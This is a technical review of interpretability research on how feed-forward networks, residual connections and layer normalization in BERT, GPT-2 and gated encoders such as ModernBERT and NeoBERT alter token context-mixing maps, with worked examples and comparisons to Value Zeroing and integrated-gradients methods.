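The residual connection usually reduces the effect more in trained models than in this example. The example's network produces a vector of length 6.0, and the vector that bypasses it has length 5.1. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the bypassing vector was more than twice as long as the network's output in most layers. If the example's output shrank to half the length of the bypassing vector, B's share after the residual connection would be 50%, leaving about a third of the rise from 40% to 73%.

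The bypassed vector dominates less in BERT's layers 10 and 11. These are also among the layers where the feed-forward network changes the map most, and in both, pairs of tokens within one word and within one name gained more than matched pairs. If this larger gain remains after the residual connection in any layer, it is most likely to do so in these two.

The comparison uses the lengths of whole vectors, though, and contributions can cancel when they are added together. If the network turns two tokens' contributions into $(5, 0)$ and $(-4, 0)$, its output has length 1, but the parts that enter the map have lengths 5 and 4. A short output therefore doesn't guarantee that the residual connection outweighs the network for every pair.

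In GPT-2 the residual connection is the last step of the layer. The ICLR version gives an example from GPT-2's third layer, with the input "She loves math rather than engaging in". The feed-forward network strengthens the contribution of "rather" to "than", which completes the set phrase "rather than". The next layer normalizes the output vector before its attention uses it, but the unnormalized vector also passes through that layer's own residual connection.

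### The formula as printed

The appendix of the ICLR version has a different formula for the second residual connection:

$$z_{i \leftarrow j} = \begin{cases} c_{i \leftarrow j} M_i & j \neq i \\ c_{i \leftarrow i} M_i + c_{i \leftarrow i} & j = i \end{cases}$$

This adds the bypassed part only for the token itself. The other tokens' parts of the bypassed vector disappear, along with the attention block's biases, so the contributions no longer add up to the vector that the layer computes. (An earlier line of the derivation also omits what the token itself contributes through the network, which the final formula restores.)

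The formula has the same form as the one for the first residual connection, where it is correct because the vector $x_i$ that enters the layer counts entirely as token $i$'s own. By the second residual connection, attention has already mixed other tokens into the vector, so each of them should be credited with its part. In GlobEnc, Modarressi and colleagues divide the bypassed vector among the tokens in this way. *DecompX* does the same and adds each token's part to what that token contributed through the feed-forward network.

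If the worked example describes the output at A's position, the printed formula gives A 53% and B 47%. At B's position, the same vectors would give A 20% and B 80%. The correct shares are 43% for A and 57% for B in both cases.

Under the printed formula, the residual connection also could not undo the strengthening of one context token relative to another, because it would change only the diagonal of the map and leave every contribution from the context as the network produced it. The argument that the residual connection weakens the network's effect on word pairs therefore depends on the token-by-token formula.

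Kobayashi and colleagues had not released their code as of November 2025, so it can't be used to check whether the mistake in the text is also in the calculations. If so, it affects the map after the second residual connection and BERT's map change of 0.27 for layer normalization, which is measured from that map. It doesn't affect the network's own map change of 0.21 or the comparison of whole vectors, because neither depends on how the bypass is divided.

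### Shrinking the outlier dimensions

As in the attention block, layer normalization can then change the shares only through the means of the parts and the learned weights $\gamma$.

In the worked example, A's and B's parts both have mean zero, and the standard deviation is 5.3. If the layer normalization weights are $(1, 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, A's part becomes $(0.85, -0.85, 0, 0)$ and B's becomes $(0, 0, 0.57, -0.57)$, with lengths of 1.2 and 0.8. The shares return to 60% and 40%, the same as before the feed-forward network.

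These weights restore the shares because they are small in the coordinates where the network's output is large. BERT's weights follow a similar pattern. Kobayashi and colleagues found correlations of −0.45 to −0.78 between the weights and the size of the feed-forward output in each coordinate. The network's largest output values are in outlier dimensions, some of which also reflect word frequency, and the normalization shrinks those dimensions most.

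The layer normalization weight vector $\gamma$ is the same for every token in every text, while the matrix $M_i$ depends on the context at position $i$. Layer normalization can therefore counteract a tendency to write large values into certain coordinates, but it can't adjust to a change that the network makes for one phrase but not another.

The network's behaviour varies a good deal. In *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), Mickus, Paperno and Constant tested how closely a fixed linear map could reproduce each feed-forward network in BERT-base. They fitted the maps to nearly 900,000 tokens from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Depending on the layer, the maps left between 30% and 60% of the variance in the output unexplained. Some of this variation may not affect the tokens' shares, but it could include changes that fixed weights can't reverse.

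### Eight coordinates out of 768

To see how much of the network's effect depends on the outlier dimensions, Kobayashi and colleagues recomputed the map change without the 1% of coordinates with the smallest normalization weights (about eight in a vector of 768).

| Average map change from the feed-forward network | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Without the 1% with the smallest weights | 0.09 | 0.02 |

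Under the earlier assumption of a joint normal distribution, the chance that two random cells swap order falls to about one in eight in BERT and one in sixteen in GPT-2 when about eight numbers per vector are left out. More than half of the change in BERT and nearly all of it in GPT-2 thus depends on these few numbers.

This result has two possible explanations. The feed-forward network may really write large values that the normalization then reduces. Or the contributions may hardly have changed, and Euclidean length may have exaggerated a difference in a few coordinates because it squares them.

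Suppose two context tokens, B and C, have contributions of length 5 and 4. The network's only change is to add 6 to C's contribution in a coordinate where it was zero. C's length rises to 7.2, which is more than B's. A normalization weight of 0.1 on that coordinate then reduces the 6 to 0.6, and C's length falls to 4.04, below B's again. One could say that the network strengthened C and the normalization reversed this, or that C was stronger than B only in one coordinate, which the next layer receives at a tenth of its size.

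Layer normalization's weights are small where the feed-forward network's output is large. This is the best evidence for a real mechanism, because the weights were learned in training rather than chosen by the researchers. Puccetti and colleagues changed BERT's predictions by disabling two of the outlier dimensions, so a measure that ignored these dimensions altogether would miss something the model uses.

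For the claim about context mixing, however, the problem with length is more serious. Later components of BERT receive the network's output only after the residual connection and normalization have acted on it. The map change of 0.21 therefore describes an intermediate result in which a few coordinates count for far more than they do in the vector that the next layer receives. The evidence for a real effect is even weaker in GPT-2, where only 0.02 of the change remains without those coordinates. BERT's remaining 0.09 is better evidence that the network changes the mix of tokens, although the average doesn't identify which pairs account for it.

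Kobayashi and colleagues also suggest that the outlier dimensions might act as flags. A flag could still work after the normalization had shrunk it, because multiplying a coordinate by 0.1 doesn't erase it, and the next layer's weight matrices could enlarge it again. Contribution maps measure length, so cancellation in them doesn't mean that the information is gone.

### The map of the whole layer

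In their February 2023 preprint, Kobayashi and colleagues compared two maps for BERT-base, one computed from attention and the first residual connection and the other from the complete layer. The rank correlation between the maps was 0.99, so the two normalizations, the feed-forward network and the second residual connection together barely changed the order of the cells.

Given the 0.99, the preprint's calculations probably credited the bypassed vector token by token, whatever formula the later appendix gives. If they had credited it only to the token itself, all contributions from context would have had to come through the feed-forward network, and their order would probably have differed more from their order before the network.

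The second normalization doesn't only counteract the feed-forward network. The first normalization had lowered the correlation with the map of attention and residual connection to 0.91, so a later step must have reversed part of that change too. The comparison with a gradient-based measure that led Modarressi and colleagues to include the second normalization in GlobEnc suggests that this is the step. On three classification tasks, they found these rank correlations:

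| Steps in the map | Sentiment of film reviews | Relation between two sentences | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and first residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| With the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| With both normalizations and the second residual connection | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

These maps exclude the feed-forward network's effect on the shares, so the second normalization must be offsetting the first here. The 0.99 may result as much from this offset as from any cancellation between the network and the normalization.

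A correlation of 0.99 also allows more change than it seems to. It corresponds to a map change of 0.01, and the same change would result from randomly reordering the largest 21.5% of the cells and leaving the rest alone. In a passage of 122 tokens, those cells are the 3,200 largest contributions, which would include most of the pairs that matter to an output.

The preprint reports that each component it adds to the analysis changes the mixing for particular pairs, such as the parts of a name. But a pair's share can change at every step and still end up where it began, as it does for tokens A and B. A direct check would be to repeat the comparison with matched pairs on the 1,000 news sequences used for the test of names, measuring each pair's share at the end of the layer instead of right after the network. Until someone does this, the higher scores for names and word pieces are stronger evidence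 about the feed-forward network than about what BERT passes from one layer to the next. The preference is most likely to survive in layers 10 and 11, where the bypassed vector is less dominant.

### Cancelled effects and missing effects

Kobayashi and colleagues see the cancellation as a sign that the transformer layer is redundant. They note that other researchers have successfully removed parts of the attention mechanism, parts of the feed-forward network, or both. But two steps that cancel each other in the map may still be needed, because each may depend on the other.

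The worked example makes this clear if one removes the network and leaves everything else in place:

| Shares of A and B | With the network | Without the network |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the attention block | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% |
| After the feed-forward network | 27% and 73% | |
| After the residual connection | 43% and 57% | 60% and 40% |
| After layer normalization | 60% and 40% | 75% and 25% |

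The shares are the same in the first and last rows because the network compensated for the layer normalization. Without the network, the same normalization weights would have halved B's part, and B would have ended with 25% instead of 40%. Comparing only those two rows therefore misses the network's effect.

A high correlation between the start and the end of a layer therefore doesn't measure how much the feed-forward network affects the final mix. Measuring that requires comparing the complete layer's map with a second map, close to the one in GlobEnc, that includes both normalizations and the residual connection but not the network's output. If these two maps also correlated at 0.99, the network would have little effect on the mixing within a layer.

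A feed-forward network can leave the context-mixing map unchanged and still matter in other ways. For example, it could add a fact about Tokyo to the vector at a masked position without changing the relative lengths of the contributions. The knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found affect BERT's answers whether or not they alter each token's share.

### The feed-forward share of the final vector

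Mickus and colleagues looked at the same vectors from another side. Instead of dividing a vector among the input tokens, they divided it among the components that had written to it. They expressed every vector in BERT-base as a sum of four terms: the original input embedding, everything that attention had added so far, everything that the feed-forward networks had added, and the biases. Each term $t$ of a vector $e$ then received the share

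$$\mu(e, t) = \frac{e \cdot t}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

The four shares always sum to 1. A term's share depends only on the component of the term that lies along the final vector, whereas its length depends on the whole term. In the earlier example with the parts $(3, 0)$, $(-3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the two parts that cancel each have a share of 0, and the third has a share of 1.

The feed-forward term's share was at least 40% in most layers, while attention's share never averaged above 30%. The input embedding dominated at first but accounted for only 4.5% of the vector after the last layer. The biases contributed up to 23% of the final vector, and in layer 11 they were the largest of the four terms.

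This is compatible with the finding that the bypassed vector is more than twice as long as the network's output. That finding compares the two within one layer, and the bypassed vector already contains the output of all the earlier feed-forward networks. Small additions in every layer can add up to the largest part of the result. Suppose each layer's new vector consisted of 75% of the old one, 15% from the feed-forward network and 10% from attention. After 12 layers, the original input would account for about 3%, attention for 39% and the feed-forward networks for 58%.

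The order of the steps somewhat favours the feed-forward networks. Mickus and colleagues note that each network adds its output to the vector after attention does, so that output passes through one fewer normalization. They expect this to affect the relative size of the attention and feed-forward terms.

The feed-forward networks' shares also don't measure context mixing. Each network takes in a vector that attention has already mixed, so its output can contain much context, but the method attributes all of that output to the network. The attention term also includes what a token contributes to itself. A feed-forward share of 0.4 shows that a large amount of the networks' output remains after the residual connections and normalizations, but not that the networks changed which tokens the vector draws on.

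Mickus and colleagues' tests on separate tasks come closer to answering that question. They trained simple classifiers to recover a masked token from one term at a time. The feed-forward term alone gave the right token in about 54% of cases, better than attention's term, although the best results needed both. They then tried to identify which sense of an ambiguous word a text used, which requires the surrounding words. Attention's term did best on this task, and removing the feed-forward term from the full vector improved accuracy.

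If the feed-forward networks mainly made the relevant context more prominent, we would expect their output to help distinguish word senses too. The result weakens that expectation but doesn't refute it, because distinguishing senses may need different context from the kind the networks strengthen, and a useful context signal may be hard for a simple classifier to separate from the rest of the networks' output.

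## How far the findings hold across models, texts and measuring choices

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the overall map change in 13 models, but ran their more detailed tests on only one or two. Eleven of the models are masked language models: six sizes of BERT, three more copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, and two sizes of RoBERTa. The other two, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, predict text from left to right. The February 2023 preprint gives results only for BERT-base and mentions the other masked models behaved similarly, while the ICLR version has charts for all 13.

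| Measurement | Models | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Map change at each step | All 13 | Wikipedia; film reviews for BERT-base and GPT-2 |
| Bypassed vector and normalization weights compared with the network's output | All except OPT-125M | Wikipedia; film reviews for BERT-base and GPT-2 |
| Hand-labelled pairs | BERT-base, GPT-2 | Wikipedia, film reviews |
| Word pieces and names against pairs at equal distance | BERT-base | Wikipedia, news |
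| Map change without the outlier dimensions | BERT-base, GPT-2 | Wikipedia |
| Integrated gradients against Shapley values | BERT-tiny | Ten film-review inputs |

The finding that the network changes the map is therefore much better tested than the finding about which pairs it favours. The firmest evidence on pairs comes from the matched tests, which cover only one copy of one model. Other copies could give different results, as retrained copies of BERT-base did in the 2021 results on word frequency.

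### Early layers and late layers

In the masked models, the feed-forward network and the normalization after it change the map most in the middle to late layers, while in GPT-2 and OPT-125M the network changes it most in the early layers. The three retrained copies of BERT-base and both RoBERTa models show the same pattern as the other masked models, so the pattern doesn't depend on one training run.

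The cause of the early peak in the left-to-right models is unclear, because they differ from the masked models in more than their training task. All the masked models in the sample use Post-LN, and both left-to-right models use Pre-LN. The peak could come from predicting the next word, from attention that reaches only backwards, or from the position of the normalization. A masked model with Pre-LN would help to separate these explanations, but Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test one.

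The kinds of pairs at the top of GPT-2's list also change with depth. In the first three layers, most are pieces of one word, such as "sever" and "al", or words from a set phrase, such as "since" and "then". The last layer's list includes pairs with no obvious connection, such as "supplied" and "also".

GPT-2's list also casts doubt on the direction of BERT's pairs. It gives "al" before "sever", the reverse of their order in "several". Since a GPT-2 token can receive only from earlier tokens, the list must put the receiving token first. The preprint's notation for BERT puts the contributing token first, which would mean that "opera" contributes to "soap". But the ICLR version prints the same BERT pairs in the same order alongside GPT-2's. If both lists follow one convention, "soap" contributes to "opera" and "charged" to "with", so the earlier word contributes to the later one in these BERT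 examples too.

### Wikipedia and film reviews

The film review text consists of the 872 sentences in the validation set of SST-2, whose sentences are labelled positive or negative. The map changes were similar to those on Wikipedia. This is a useful check because BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so its training data may have included the Wikipedia passages.

The researchers also labelled the 50 highest-scoring pairs per layer on the film reviews, for BERT-base and GPT-2. The overall mix of categories was similar to the one on Wikipedia, with minor differences, including in the numbers of word pieces and repeated words. The researchers attribute these differences to the texts. An encyclopedia has more rare names for the tokenizer to split, and a word has more chances to recur in a passage of 122 tokens than in a single sentence from a review.

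The similarity doesn't make the labels more objective, because the same procedure produced them both times. The tests also don't cover other languages, dialogue or computer code. Code often repeats identifiers, which could affect the results if the late layers favour repeated words.

### Cancellation in other models

In every model, the map differs most from its starting point right after the feed-forward network, then moves back towards it by the end of the block. In every model for which the researchers report the comparison, the vector that bypasses the network is more than twice as long as the network's output in more than half of the layers.

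The correlations between the normalization's weights and the size of the feed-forward output, which are negative where the normalization shrinks the network's largest values, vary more from model to model. The ranges cover only the layers where the network changes the map most:

| Model | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT-large | −0.38 to −0.93 |
| BERT-base, three retrained copies | −0.48 to −0.74 |
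| BERT-medium | −0.32 to −0.47 |
| BERT-small | −0.56 to −0.76 |
| BERT-mini | −0.55 to −0.73 |
| BERT-tiny | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.02 to −0.28 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.01 to −0.14 |

RoBERTa is the exception, at least by this measure. Its Spearman correlations, which compare only rankings, are much stronger, ranging from −0.46 to −0.56 in RoBERTa-large. For RoBERTa-base, the paper gives "0.80 to -0.94", probably missing a minus sign before 0.80, since the text describes these correlations as large.

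The two measures can disagree because a few extreme values dominate a Pearson correlation. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has an enormous output and the rest are about equal. The correlation then depends almost entirely on that coordinate's weight, and is about the number of standard deviations the weight lies above the average, divided by 27.7. An average weight would give 0, and a weight three standard deviations below average would give only −0.11, even though the normalization shrinks that coordinate strongly.

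RoBERTa's weak Pearson values are consistent with two explanations. The normalization may shrink the largest outliers, but too little to produce a strong linear correlation, or it may leave them unchanged and shrink only the moderately large coordinates. The Spearman values can't distinguish between these because a handful of outliers hardly affects a ranking of hundreds of coordinates. Recomputing RoBERTa's map change without its outlier dimensions would help, but the researchers did this only for BERT-base and GPT-2.

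### Shapley values and the choice of components

Kobayashi and colleagues recomputed the map changes with Shapley values to check whether their results depend on integrated gradients (IG). They calculated the Shapley values exactly and with two approximations that sample combinations of tokens. All three gave results similar to IG's.

The test used only BERT-tiny, which has two layers, and ten inputs of at most 15 tokens. BERT-tiny is also a poor substitute for BERT-base, since its attention lengthens vectors instead of shrinking them. The comparison covered only the overall change in the map at each step, so it doesn't establish that both rules would pick out the same word pairs.

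A larger test would have taken too long. With 15 tokens, each Shapley method had to evaluate 32,768 subsets and took more than 15 minutes, while IG took less than a second. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule needs much less computation, which would make a check on BERT-base practical.

The results can also depend on which components are included. In the preprint, the researchers listed the ten pairs in each layer of BERT-base that gained most from the feed-forward network alone, and the ten that gained most from the network together with both normalizations and the second residual connection. The two lists share eight pairs in layer 1, four in layer 10 and none in layer 11, where the network-only list consists mostly of repeated words, such as "highway" paired with "highway". The limited overlap in layers 10 and 11 weakens the expectation that the network's preferences survive best there. However,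 the wider list for both layers does include pairs made up of pieces of one word.

### Computing cost and independent repetition

The researchers timed their analysis on six sizes of BERT, using a single graphics card. Running time increased with text length, and more steeply in larger models. The largest models they tested have about 350 million parameters.

Even with the closed form for GELU, the analysis must pass 14,884 contribution vectors through both matrices of the feed-forward network for a text of 122 tokens. The ordinary computation passes only 122 vectors through them, so the analysis needs 122 times as many multiplications at this step. A text of 8,192 tokens, which ModernBERT accepts, would have about 67 million contribution vectors per layer.

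No independent group appears to have repeated the measurements. Repeating them would be especially valuable because the code is unreleased and the printed formula for the second residual connection contains an error. Another group could now use the closed form to recompute the map changes and FF-amp scores for BERT-base without the original code.

### Gated networks

Other recent encoders (models that, like BERT, read text in both directions) share ModernBERT's gated feed-forward network. NeoBERT, which Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues (2025) introduced, uses the SwiGLU design:

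$$\operatorname{FF}(x) = \bigl(\operatorname{SiLU}(xW_G) \odot xW_U\bigr)\,W_D, \qquad \operatorname{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

For one neuron, token $j$ contributes $u_j$ to the sum that reaches the gate, $u = \sum_j u_j$, and $v_j$ to the sum that reaches the other path, $v = \sum_j v_j$. The neuron's output is $\operatorname{SiLU}(u)\cdot v$. BERT's single factor $g(s)/s$ is no longer enough, because a token may contribute much to one sum and little to the other.

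Kobayashi and colleagues list SwiGLU among the activation functions that their decomposition covers. But their derivation starts from a function of one sum, so their formula doesn't apply to the product as it stands. IG itself still works. Write $g$ for SiLU. At point $\alpha$ on the path from zero, the slope with respect to $v_j$ is $g(\alpha u)$, and the slope with respect to $u_j$ is $\alpha v\,g'(\alpha u)$. Integrating both, the second by parts, gives

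$$\operatorname{IG}_j = v_j\,\bar g(u) + u_j\,v\,\frac{g(u) - \bar g(u)}{u}, \qquad \bar g(u) = \int_0^1 g(\alpha u)\,d\alpha$$

The first term is the credit for what token $j$ sent through the gate, and the second is its credit for opening or closing the gate. Summed over all tokens, they give $g(u)\,v$, so completeness holds. The average $\bar g$ has an exact form for SiLU:

$$\bar g(u) = \ln(1+e^u) + \frac{\operatorname{Li}_2(-e^u) + \pi^2/12}{u}$$

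where $\operatorname{Li}_2$ is the dilogarithm, a standard function in mathematical software. For the GELU gate in ModernBERT, the average is $\bigl[(u^2-1)\Phi(u) + u\,\varphi(u) + \tfrac12\bigr]/(2u)$.

Suppose token A sends 2 to the gate and nothing to the other path, while token B sends 3 to the other path and nothing to the gate. The output is 5.28, of which IG credits 2.94 to A and 2.34 to B. A gets more than half of the total credit for letting B's signal through. IG doesn't give this kind of credit in BERT.

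The formula behaves less well when the gate is nearly closed:

| Gate sum $u$ | Output for $v = 1$ | Credit to the other path | Credit to the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.07 | −0.18 | 0.11 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 1.82 | 2.11 |

At −4, the two credits have opposite signs, and each is larger in magnitude than the output. They reflect values along the straight path from zero, including some at which the gate lets more through. If different tokens supply the two sums, a contribution map based on length would count both credits in full, although they nearly cancel.

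The two factors are the same for every token at a given position, so the network still applies a single matrix to all contribution vectors. If $p$ and $q$ hold the factors for the neurons' two paths, that matrix is $(W_U \operatorname{diag}(p) + W_G \operatorname{diag}(q))\,W_D$.

Other methods divide the product differently. *MambaLRP* (2024) points out that multiplying inputs by their gradients counts a product twice, once through each factor, and corrects this by giving each factor half the credit. *RelP* (2025) applies this half rule to Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gates, but not to GPT-2. Under the half rule, A and B in the example would each get 2.64. A method that treats the gate as a fixed number would give all 5.28 to B.

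Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). One splits products equally, and the other treats attention weights as fixed and gives all the credit to the vectors they multiply. They checked how often each method ranked a verb's subject among the two most relevant tokens:

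| Model | Equal halves | Attention weights fixed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78% | 69% |
| GPT-2 small | 71% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88% | 69% |

Which rule works better depends on the model, and Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why. BERT and GPT-2 have no gates, so the results for those models concern products inside attention and don't show which rule suits a gated feed-forward network.

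### Newer encoders

No one seems to have published map changes or FF-amp scores for a gated masked language model. The nearest work is on models that generate text. In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) divided the feed-forward output among input tokens in several Llama and Qwen2 models. They tested the scores by masking the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. They did not measure how the feed-forward network changed the tokens' shares.

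Their rule would also be hard to use for that purpose. It divides each neuron's output in proportion to $e^{a_m}$, where $a_m$ is token $m$'s contribution to the neuron's input, so a token that contributes nothing still gets some credit. If one token contributes 3 and 121 others contribute 0, the first gets only 14% of the output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also handles SwiGLU and builds on the same line of work as Kobayashi and colleagues, but it divides outputs among attention heads and neurons instead of tokens.

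The missing measurements matter more as these designs spread. *NeoDictaBERT* (2025), for example, adopts NeoBERT's architecture for Hebrew. But the older models are still heavily used. Le Breton and colleagues counted more than 110 million combined downloads of BERT and RoBERTa.

Some of the other changes would make the analysis simpler. Warner and colleagues removed the biases from ModernBERT's feed-forward networks and layer normalizations, and NeoBERT has no biases either, so there is no need to decide whether to include them in IG's baseline. NeoBERT uses RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and so can change the tokens' shares only through its learned weights.

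In ModernBERT, only every third layer lets each token attend to the whole text, and the others use a window of 128 tokens. In a text of 8,192 tokens, that window covers less than 2% of each row of the map. The remaining cells are zero before and after the feed-forward network, so a measurement of map change would have to leave them out, as with the later tokens in GPT-2.

Existing encoders offer a way to test the gate and the position of the normalization separately:

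| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | BERT, RoBERTa | NomicBERT |
| Pre-LN | NeoBERT's baseline | ModernBERT, NeoBERT |

NomicBERT, another recent encoder, uses SwiGLU but places the normalization where BERT does. For NeoBERT, Le Breton and colleagues trained a baseline similar to BERT-base but with Pre-LN, then made a series of modifications to it. Analyzing this baseline would require no new rule for dividing credit and would show whether the change in context mixing still peaks in the middle to late layers when a masked model uses Pre-LN. The next model in the series adds the gate, but it also changes the position encoding and the type of normalization, so comparing the two would not isolate the gate's effect.

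## Checking the effect with methods that do not rely on vector length

The map changes and FF-amp scores are computed from the lengths of contribution vectors. Because length ignores cancellation and overweights outlier dimensions, the measure itself could produce some of the change. Other researchers have studied the same layers by removing a token's contribution, attributing the change in a layer's output to tokens, or altering the feed-forward network's output. Few of them set out to measure context mixing, and most experiments that alter the network use left-to-right models.

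### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues' *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced Value Zeroing, which measures how far one token's output moves when another token contributes nothing. To score input token $j$'s influence on output token $i$, it replaces $j$'s value vector with zeros in every attention head, runs the rest of the layer, and compares the new output with the original:

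$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\bigl(y_i^{\neg j},\, y_i\bigr)$$

The queries and keys don't change, so neither do the attention weights. Everything after attention changes in response to the removal, including the standard deviations in layer normalization and the fraction of its input that each feed-forward neuron lets through. Norm-based analysis holds both of these quantities fixed. If "##night" switches on a neuron that carries the signal from "fort", Value Zeroing can detect this.

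The researchers tested the scores on BLiMP, which contains pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" is the only cue that the verb should be "do" instead of "does". They masked the verb, or another word that must agree with a cue, in 2,138 test sentences. BERT-base chose the right form in 96% of cases, so it must use the cue somewhere. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the cue words a larger share of the masked position's scores than the other context-mixing methods did. Results were similar for RoBERTa and ELECTRA (another model that reads in both directions), and raw attention weights did worse than random numbers.

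Two further tests compared the methods with something outside the maps. In the probing test, a simple classifier tried to tell from the masked position's vector whether the cue was singular or plural, and the researchers checked whether it did better in the layers where a method gave the cue more weight. In the blank-out test, they blanked out input tokens one at a time, recorded how far the probability of the right word fell, and compared these falls with each method's scores combined over all layers. The rank correlations for BERT before any further training on the task were:

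| Method | Probing | Blank-out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| With value vectors | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| With the residual connection | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| With the first layer normalization | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The lead over the map with value vectors is modest. The probing correlations use only a dozen layers, too few to give much confidence that the difference between 0.65 and 0.52 is real. The blank-out test also removes tokens, so it may favour a method that does the same.

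Mohebbi and colleagues take the results to suggest that the second half of the layer matters for mixing. But they didn't run Value Zeroing without the feed-forward network, and their method differs from the others in how it treats the residual connection, not only in which components it covers. A map based on vector lengths adds the masked position's whole original vector to its own cell, which pushes the cue down the ranking even if the cue's contribution stays the same. If the cue had ranked first and the masked position overtook it, average precision, one of the two measures of alignment with the cue, would fall from 1 to 0.5. Value Zeroing avoids this problem because it removes only what a token sends through attention and leaves the residual connection in place.

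This difference also explains a disagreement with the 2021 study, in which Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that BERT mostly preserves a token's vector instead of mixing it. Mohebbi and colleagues object that the vector in the residual connection already contains context from earlier layers. This is a good reason not to read the 2021 study's 18.8% as the overall share of context in BERT's vectors, but the figure still describes what a single layer adds.

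Outlier dimensions seem to matter less here than in the maps based on vector length. Value Zeroing showed the same pattern when Euclidean distance or rank correlation replaced cosine distance, and rescaling the vectors to correct for outlier dimensions made no noticeable difference. However, Value Zeroing compares vectors at the end of the layer, after the second normalization has already shrunk the feed-forward network's largest values.

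To isolate the feed-forward network, one could measure the same distances just before it and again after it. The earlier example with two neurons shows what this might look like. Token A contributes $(3, -3, 0, 0)$ and token B contributes $(0, 0, 2, -2)$. Suppose that zeroing a token's value vector removes its entire contribution:

| | Distance without A | Distance without B | Shares of A and B |
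|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feed-forward network | 0.45 | 0.17 | 73% and 27% |
| After the network and residual connection | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% and 67% |
| After layer normalization | 0.45 | 0.17 | 73% and 27% |

The last row uses the normalization weights $(1, 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ from the earlier example. A score for the whole layer would equal the score before the network, even though the network had reversed the order of the two tokens. The experiment would need little new code and no rule for splitting the activation function. It would also work on left-to-right models. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) has since applied Value Zeroing to such models.

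### Two subwords and one neuron

Removing a token and crediting it measure different things, so the two approaches can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 1 from "fort", 1 from "##night" and −1 from its bias. The inputs sum to 1, so the neuron outputs 1. Removing either subword alone reduces both the sum and the output to 0. The two removal effects are therefore 1 each and add up to 2, twice the neuron's original output.

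Integrated gradients, as *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* applies them, credit 1 to each subword and −1 to the bias, which adds up to the output of 1. In this case the subwords get the same numbers from both methods, and only the totals differ. Removal counts the output once for every subword the neuron needs, and it has no entry for the bias. With unequal inputs, the subwords' own numbers differ as well:

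| From "fort" | From "##night" | Bias | Output | Credits to the subwords | Effects of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the middle row, integrated gradients again divide the credit according to input, while removal assigns the two subwords equal importance. The removal result makes more sense for a neuron that activates only when both subwords are present.

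Removal can also miss an effect, as the last row shows. Either subword alone can switch the neuron off, so removing only one changes nothing, although removing both would raise the output to 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also miss this effect, but they would attribute −0.5 to each subword if the baseline kept the bias.

If Value Zeroing and norm-based analysis ranked the same word pairs differently, we couldn't tell from that alone which was wrong. Agreement would be more informative, because measuring vector length and zeroing value vectors have mostly different weaknesses.

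### Layer-wise integrated gradients

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients to larger parts of a layer instead of single neurons. The method, layer-wise integrated gradients, moves the input vectors from a baseline to their actual values and measures the length of the resulting change in the output vector. It then divides this length among the input tokens.

Length still matters, but it is the length of the whole change, not of each token's contribution. For a linear step with a zero baseline, a token's credit is the component of its contribution along the total. Contributions that cancel, such as $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ in the earlier three-token example, therefore get no credit.

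Suzuki and colleagues used the method to check whether the shares calculated for the parts of a layer add up to those calculated for the whole. They calculated each token's share of an output vector in two ways. The direct calculation treats the layer as one function. The composed calculation multiplies a token's share of each attention head's output by that head's share of the layer's output, then adds up the products over the heads. They averaged the Euclidean distance between the two lists of shares over all layers and tokens, using BERT-base and 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text.

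The smallest average distance was 0.214 with a baseline that gives every token the vector of the output token, and 0.769 with a baseline of zeros. Moving 15 percentage points of share from one token to another would give a distance of 0.214, and moving 54 points would give 0.769. Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing these distances across baselines, because the baseline for the whole layer changes both the reference and the scale.

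The residual connection probably accounts for much of the gap. The composed calculation holds the vector in the residual connection at its actual value, so a token gets no credit for what it carries past attention. The direct calculation with a zero baseline does give that credit. When the baseline is the output token's own vector, that vector doesn't change along the path, so neither calculation credits it and the two lists agree more closely.

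The step that Suzuki and colleagues call "MLP" starts at the separate outputs of the attention heads and ends at the next layer, so it includes attention's output projection, both residual connections and both normalizations as well as the feed-forward network. Neither distance therefore measures how the feed-forward network alone changes mixing. The method could isolate the network if the step began at the output of the attention block and ended before the second residual connection.

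### How models merge subwords

The evidence on subwords is more direct, because researchers have altered the feed-forward output and observed the effect on the word. These experiments all use left-to-right models and study *detokenization*, in which a model combines the pieces of a word into one representation, usually at the last piece.

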